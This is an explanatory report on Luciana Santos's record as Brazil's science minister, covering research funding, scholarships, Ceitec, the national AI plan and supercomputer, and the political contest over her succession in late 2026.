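Lula had 37 ministries to share out in December 2022, and he probably gave one to Santos more for political than technical reasons. The PCdoB was a small but loyal ally, and Santos, its national president, would otherwise have held no public office from 1 January. Appointing her also helped bring the number of women in the new cabinet to 11.

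Santos came to the ministry with an engineering degree, a year as state science secretary and two terms in the Chamber, where she sat on the science committee. She had never been a researcher, but neither had some of her predecessors, such as Eduardo Campos, minister in 2004 and 2005. She was the first woman to head the ministry, which was created in March 1985.

Brasil de Fato reported that research had lost R$83 billion in funding between 2015 and 2021, and that the 2022 science budget was the smallest in ten years. Lula's transition team made restoring this money its first priority for the sector, and most of Santos's early promises were about funding.

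### What the ministry controls

Santos described the MCTI to senators at a hearing in May 2023 (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). The ministry has an executive secretariat, four other secretariats and several large agencies. CNPq pays scholarships and research grants. Finep manages the main research fund, the FNDCT, and lends to companies. The space agency and the nuclear energy commission also answer to the ministry. The minister chairs the FNDCT's board, which gives her more influence over research money than the ministry's own budget would.

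Her powers are limited. The Ministry of Education oversees the federal universities and Capes, which pays most postgraduate scholarships. Congress passes the budget, and the finance and planning ministries can hold back much of the spending. Santos also shared the ministry with Lula's party, the PT. Celso Pansera, a PT member and former science minister, became president of Finep in 2023. At CNPq the government chose Ricardo Galvão, a physicist whom Jair Bolsonaro's government had dismissed from the space research institute in a dispute over deforestation data.

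Santos set up a unit for science in the Amazon and revived a secretariat for social development, headed by the former PCdoB senator Inácio Arruda. She also obtained permission for the ministry's first recruitment competition in ten years, to fill 814 posts for analysts, researchers and technologists.

### Scholarships

On the day Lula named her, Santos promised to raise CNPq scholarships, which had not changed since 2013. As Congresso em Foco reported, she wanted at least to make up for inflation but was not sure there would be enough money. The transition team had proposed 40 per cent. Lula announced the new values in February 2023, for both CNPq and Capes:

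| Monthly scholarship | Before | From 2023 | Rise | Value needed to match inflation since 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate research | R$400 | R$700 | 75% | About R$700 |
| Master's | R$1,500 | R$2,100 | 40% | About R$2,600 |
| Doctorate | R$2,200 | R$3,100 | 41% | About R$3,850 |

Consumer prices had risen by roughly 75 per cent over the decade. By that measure, Santos kept her promise to undergraduates but not to master's and doctoral students, who received the increase the transition team had proposed. It was still a large rise after ten years without one. She put the cost of the whole adjustment at R$2.32 billion.

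A later programme, Conhecimento Brasil, offers grants to Brazilian researchers abroad who return or who work with teams in Brazil. When the ministry launched it in 2024, some scientists objected that returning researchers would receive R$10,000 or more a month, while a postdoctoral researcher who had stayed in Brazil received R$5,200. Santos defended the programme before the Senate in March 2025 as a way to keep and attract talent. According to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025), she reported 1,543 proposals from researchers willing to return and 979 for joint networks. The ministry was contracting 640 projects, at a cost of R$574 million over two years. The proposals show that researchers were willing to return, but they do not address the complaint about unequal pay.

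### The research fund and CNPq

The FNDCT receives levies on industries such as oil and electricity. A 2021 law forbids the government from freezing its money, but in 2022 Bolsonaro issued a provisional measure that limited spending from the fund until 2026. Congresso em Foco's *Primeira batalha de Luciana Santos* (2023) reports that the new minister made recovering about R$5 billion her first task.

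A provisional measure lapses if Congress does not approve it in time, and Lula's government waited for this one to expire. Congress then passed a bill that returned R$4.18 billion to the fund and brought its 2023 budget to R$9.96 billion. The budget rose to about R$12.7 billion in 2024 and R$14.7 billion in 2025. The fund's recovery is the strongest result of Santos's time as minister, although the 2021 law, Lula's decision and the vote in Congress all contributed to it.

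The totals overstate what laboratories received, because up to half of the fund can go into loans, mostly to companies. The government made the loans cheaper by linking them to a low reference rate, which Santos said was 2 per cent. Finep approved 760 projects under the government's industrial policy in 2023 and 1,416 in 2024.

Santos hoped to raise CNPq's budget by 30 or at most 40 per cent in her first year. It is unclear whether the budget grew that much. Larger scholarship payments can also use up a lot of new money without funding more researchers.

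She often judged Brazilian science by the gap between research and its use. In 2023 she told senators that the country ranked 12th in the world for scientific papers but 57th for innovation. In 2025 her figures were 13th and 49th. The apparent progress in innovation depends largely on the years she chose. Brazil was 57th in the Global Innovation Index in 2021, rose to 49th in 2023, and fell to 50th in 2024 and 52nd in 2025. The index uses data that are often a year or more old, so by 2025 it could reflect little of her policies' effect.

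Some of the money went into large installations. By March 2025 the ministry had spent R$458 million of a planned R$926 million on a research reactor at Iperó, in São Paulo state, which is to produce radioactive material for cancer medicine. It had also spent R$390 million of a planned R$800 million on new stations at Sirius, a particle accelerator that produces intense light for studying materials. Santos had fewer results to present for Cemaden, the centre that issues warnings of floods and landslides. The senators had called her partly to explain its structural and operational difficulties, and she pointed to R$82 million of investment and plans to monitor more municipalities.

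### Ceitec

Ceitec, a state-owned chipmaker in Porto Alegre, was Brazil's only semiconductor factory, according to Congresso em Foco. Bolsonaro's government had begun to liquidate it, arguing that it had depended on the treasury for years without covering its costs, but the federal audit court stopped the process. Santos said that the factory was essential to the country's technological development and that Brazil should not depend on imported semiconductors.

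She kept her promise to reverse Ceitec's liquidation, which Lula ended by decree in November 2023. The company then planned to make power chips from silicon carbide, a material that suits electric vehicles and solar installations. Power chips are a more realistic market for a small factory than advanced processors. But they control electric current and can't run AI models, so Ceitec's survival does little to reduce Brazil's dependence on foreign suppliers of AI hardware.

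### Women in science

Santos made no numerical promise about women when she took office, but in late 2023 the ministry and CNPq offered R$100 million for projects to bring girls and women into the exact sciences, engineering and computing.

A 2026 scholarship competition gives some idea of women's position among established researchers. It offered 5,707 scholarships and drew more than 15,000 applications. Preliminary results on gov.br, the federal government's website, showed that women made up 43 per cent of the new scholarship holders but 37 per cent of the total. Women were therefore entering this group faster than before. Many of these researchers began their careers long before 2023, so the ministry's recent programmes for girls can't explain the change.

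### The national AI plan

Brazil's 2021 AI strategy had no budget of its own. In March 2024 Lula asked the National Council of Science and Technology, which advises the president, for a plan with funding and projects. Santos's ministry organised the work, and officials and outside specialists drafted the text. In July 2024 she and the council presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) to Lula at the first national science conference in 14 years.

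The idea was therefore Lula's and much of the content came from others. Santos was responsible for turning the request into a government programme within a few months, and for finding a large part of the money in the FNDCT. The plan allots about R$23 billion for 2024 to 2028:

| Part of the plan | R$ billion |
|---|---|
| Business innovation | 13.79 |
| Infrastructure and AI development | 5.79 |
| Public services | 1.76 |
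| Training and wider use | 1.15 |
| Short-term projects | 0.44 |
| Regulation and governance | 0.10 |

More than half of the total consists of loans from the FNDCT and the national development bank, BNDES, which companies must apply for and repay. Reaching the total therefore depends partly on whether enough companies want to borrow. When Santos listed the plan's main parts for the Senate in March 2025, she named the four largest in the table but not regulation and governance, which receives less than half of 1 per cent of the money.

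### What Brazil had built by late 2026

At the same hearing, Santos said an upgrade had moved the existing Santos Dumont supercomputer from the world's top 500 into the top 100. She acknowledged that the work had begun under Marcos Pontes, Bolsonaro's science minister, and that the state oil company Petrobras had paid for its completion. She also wanted Brazil to have the world's fifth most powerful supercomputer, an aim she called daring but feasible.

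Progress on the new machine was slow. A ministry commission was still assessing a possible site in April 2026, when it visited Macaíba, near Natal in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte, according to the Santos Dumont Institute's *AI Supercomputer* (2026). On 12 August, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that the government would probably buy two machines, one American and one Chinese. Eight days later Lula announced in Macaíba a public tender for one supercomputer costing R$1 billion, which LatinNews' *Brazil's gov't to invest in supercomputer project* (2026) converts to US$193 million.

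The supercomputer was part of a larger package that also covered cloud storage, chip development and cooperation with a Chinese company. Its total value differs between reports:

- R$2.2 billion in Executive Digest's *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 ME para desenvolver IA e supercomputador* (2026)
- R$2.3 billion in Veja's *Lula anuncia investimentos de R$ 2,3 bilhões em inteligência artificial* (2026)
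- R$2.5 billion in Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026)

Each of these figures is about a tenth of the PBIA, and all are announced sums rather than spending. The money for the machine was to come from the FNDCT, and the ministry had not yet published the tender when Correio da Manhã (2026) reported on it on 24 August. Lusa (2026), the Portuguese news agency, reported that the machine should start work in late 2027. It is unclear how much of the R$23 billion the government had paid out by the end of 2026.

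The government expects the supercomputer to reach 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 quintillion calculations per second, and to rank among the world's ten largest for AI. It could rank that high only if private companies' machines were left out. Elon Musk's xAI opened a data centre in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of roughly one petaflop in the arithmetic common in AI training. The Brazilian machine would be very valuable to universities and small firms, which could use it to train specialised models, but it would be far too small to compete with those of the leading AI companies.

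Other parts of the plan were at an early stage. Strickland and Borges (2026), in *Infraestrutura ainda é desafio para soberania digital*, described plans for a Brazilian Cloud run by public and private partners, and for Brazil to take part in international work on RISC-V, an open standard for chip design. The Federal University of Minas Gerais was to set up a national centre for algorithmic transparency and trustworthy AI, which would develop ways to audit AI systems and assess their risks. The centre's role is scientific, so it would not have a regulator's power to stop a company from releasing a model.

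### Her views on AI

Santos presents AI above all as a question of national independence. In March 2025 she told senators that Brazil's dependence on foreign language models was "nefasta" (harmful) because these models carried the biases of other cultures. She said, for example, that they credited the Wright brothers, rather than the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont, with developing aviation. This example is weaker than her general point, because a Brazilian model that simply credited Santos-Dumont would also be biased. The Wrights flew in 1903 and Santos-Dumont in 1906, and the Brazilian claim depends on counting his as the first proper flight because his aircraft took off on wheels before a crowd in Paris.

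She named three Brazilian models: Sabiá, Amazônia and SoberanIA, which is a project of the state of Piauí. She gave SoberanIA's size as 100 million "words, parameters", which are two different measures. Either figure would be very small for a modern language model, so she probably misspoke.

Romes Heriberto de Araújo, a software engineering lecturer whom Strickland and Borges interviewed, supports a more limited sovereignty. He calls complete self-sufficiency an illusion because Brazil would still import chips and some of the underlying models. He thinks the country should adapt models to Portuguese, keep control of its data, train people and learn to audit AI systems. He sees the best prospects in fields where Brazil is already strong, especially farming, but warns that public data are scattered and poorly standardised. Much of the PBIA fits this approach, and Santos also spoke of learning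 from foreign partners, including the supercomputing centre in Barcelona. She and Araújo therefore differ mainly over how much independence this work can bring.

Santos told the senators that Brazil would be short of 500,000 information technology workers by 2030, and that people could train as programmers in two and a half years for jobs paying R$3,000 to R$4,000 a month. Her ministry had 23,000 students in one such programme over two years. It also offered 35,000 places in a cybersecurity course, for which 100,000 people applied, and was about to repeat it. The forecast of a shortage has since become much less certain as AI systems take over more routine programming.

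Carlos Viana, the senator who chaired her hearing in May 2023, took a darker view of AI. He warned that generative AI could eliminate a huge number of formal jobs, and said that rules should neither block progress nor be so loose that society risked losing control. In her opening reply, Santos treated digital transformation as one of several national challenges, along with climate change, the energy transition and hunger. When she presented the PBIA in 2025, the problems she raised were dependence, bias and the need for skills and computing power. Her position on severe risks from advanced AI, including a loss of human control, is uncertain, as are her detailed views on regulation. Regulation is mainly a matter for Congress, where the Senate passed a general AI bill in December 2024.

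### The contest for the ministry

Lula won re-election in October 2026, and his new term begins on 5 January 2027. In the same elections, João Campos, the president of the PSB and a son of Eduardo Campos, ran for governor of Pernambuco and lost to the incumbent, Raquel Lyra. He had given up the mayoralty of Recife to run, so the defeat left him without an office.

By early November, columnists were discussing Santos's possible successors. Queiroz (2026), in the opinion column *Nem esperou a Luciana cair*, named Campos and Gilberto Kassab, president of the centre-right PSD. The column was hostile to Francilene Procópio Garcia, president of the Brazilian Society for the Advancement of Science (SBPC). Queiroz accused her of seeking the post and suggested a conflict of interest because the society receives money from the ministry.

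The report on 2 December that Lula wanted Campos gave two political reasons. According to Vera Rosa's article for the newspaper Estadão, Lula hoped to strengthen his support in Congress by bringing party presidents into the cabinet, and planned to expand the ministry so that it could develop a Brazilian AI. The PSB was already due to receive the new Ministry of Public Security, under Vice-President Geraldo Alckmin. Melo added that the party might also take over key MCTI posts held by the PT, which would give Campos more control of the ministry than Santos has had. Lourenço (2026), in *Lula avança na montagem do quarto governo*, also named Campos among those under negotiation but stressed that there was no final list.

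None of these reports attributes the proposed change to Santos's performance. She is vulnerable because Lula needs the ministry for a larger ally. The PCdoB may still keep a place in the cabinet, as Bezerra de Melo expected in November, though it is unclear whether Santos would fill it. There had also been talk of putting her in charge of a state-owned company, but a 2016 law rules this out because it bars people who have held leading party positions in the previous three years.

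Lula had arranged to meet Santos and Nádia Campeão, the party's interim president, in the week of 7 December. On 6 December he said he would begin confirming more ministers the following week. By then he had confirmed only Alckmin and the banker Luiz Carlos Trabuco, his choice for finance, Gaudêncio (2026) reported on 7 December in *Lula deve anunciar ministros na próxima semana; João Campos está entre cotados*. Santos was still minister, and Lula had not announced a successor.
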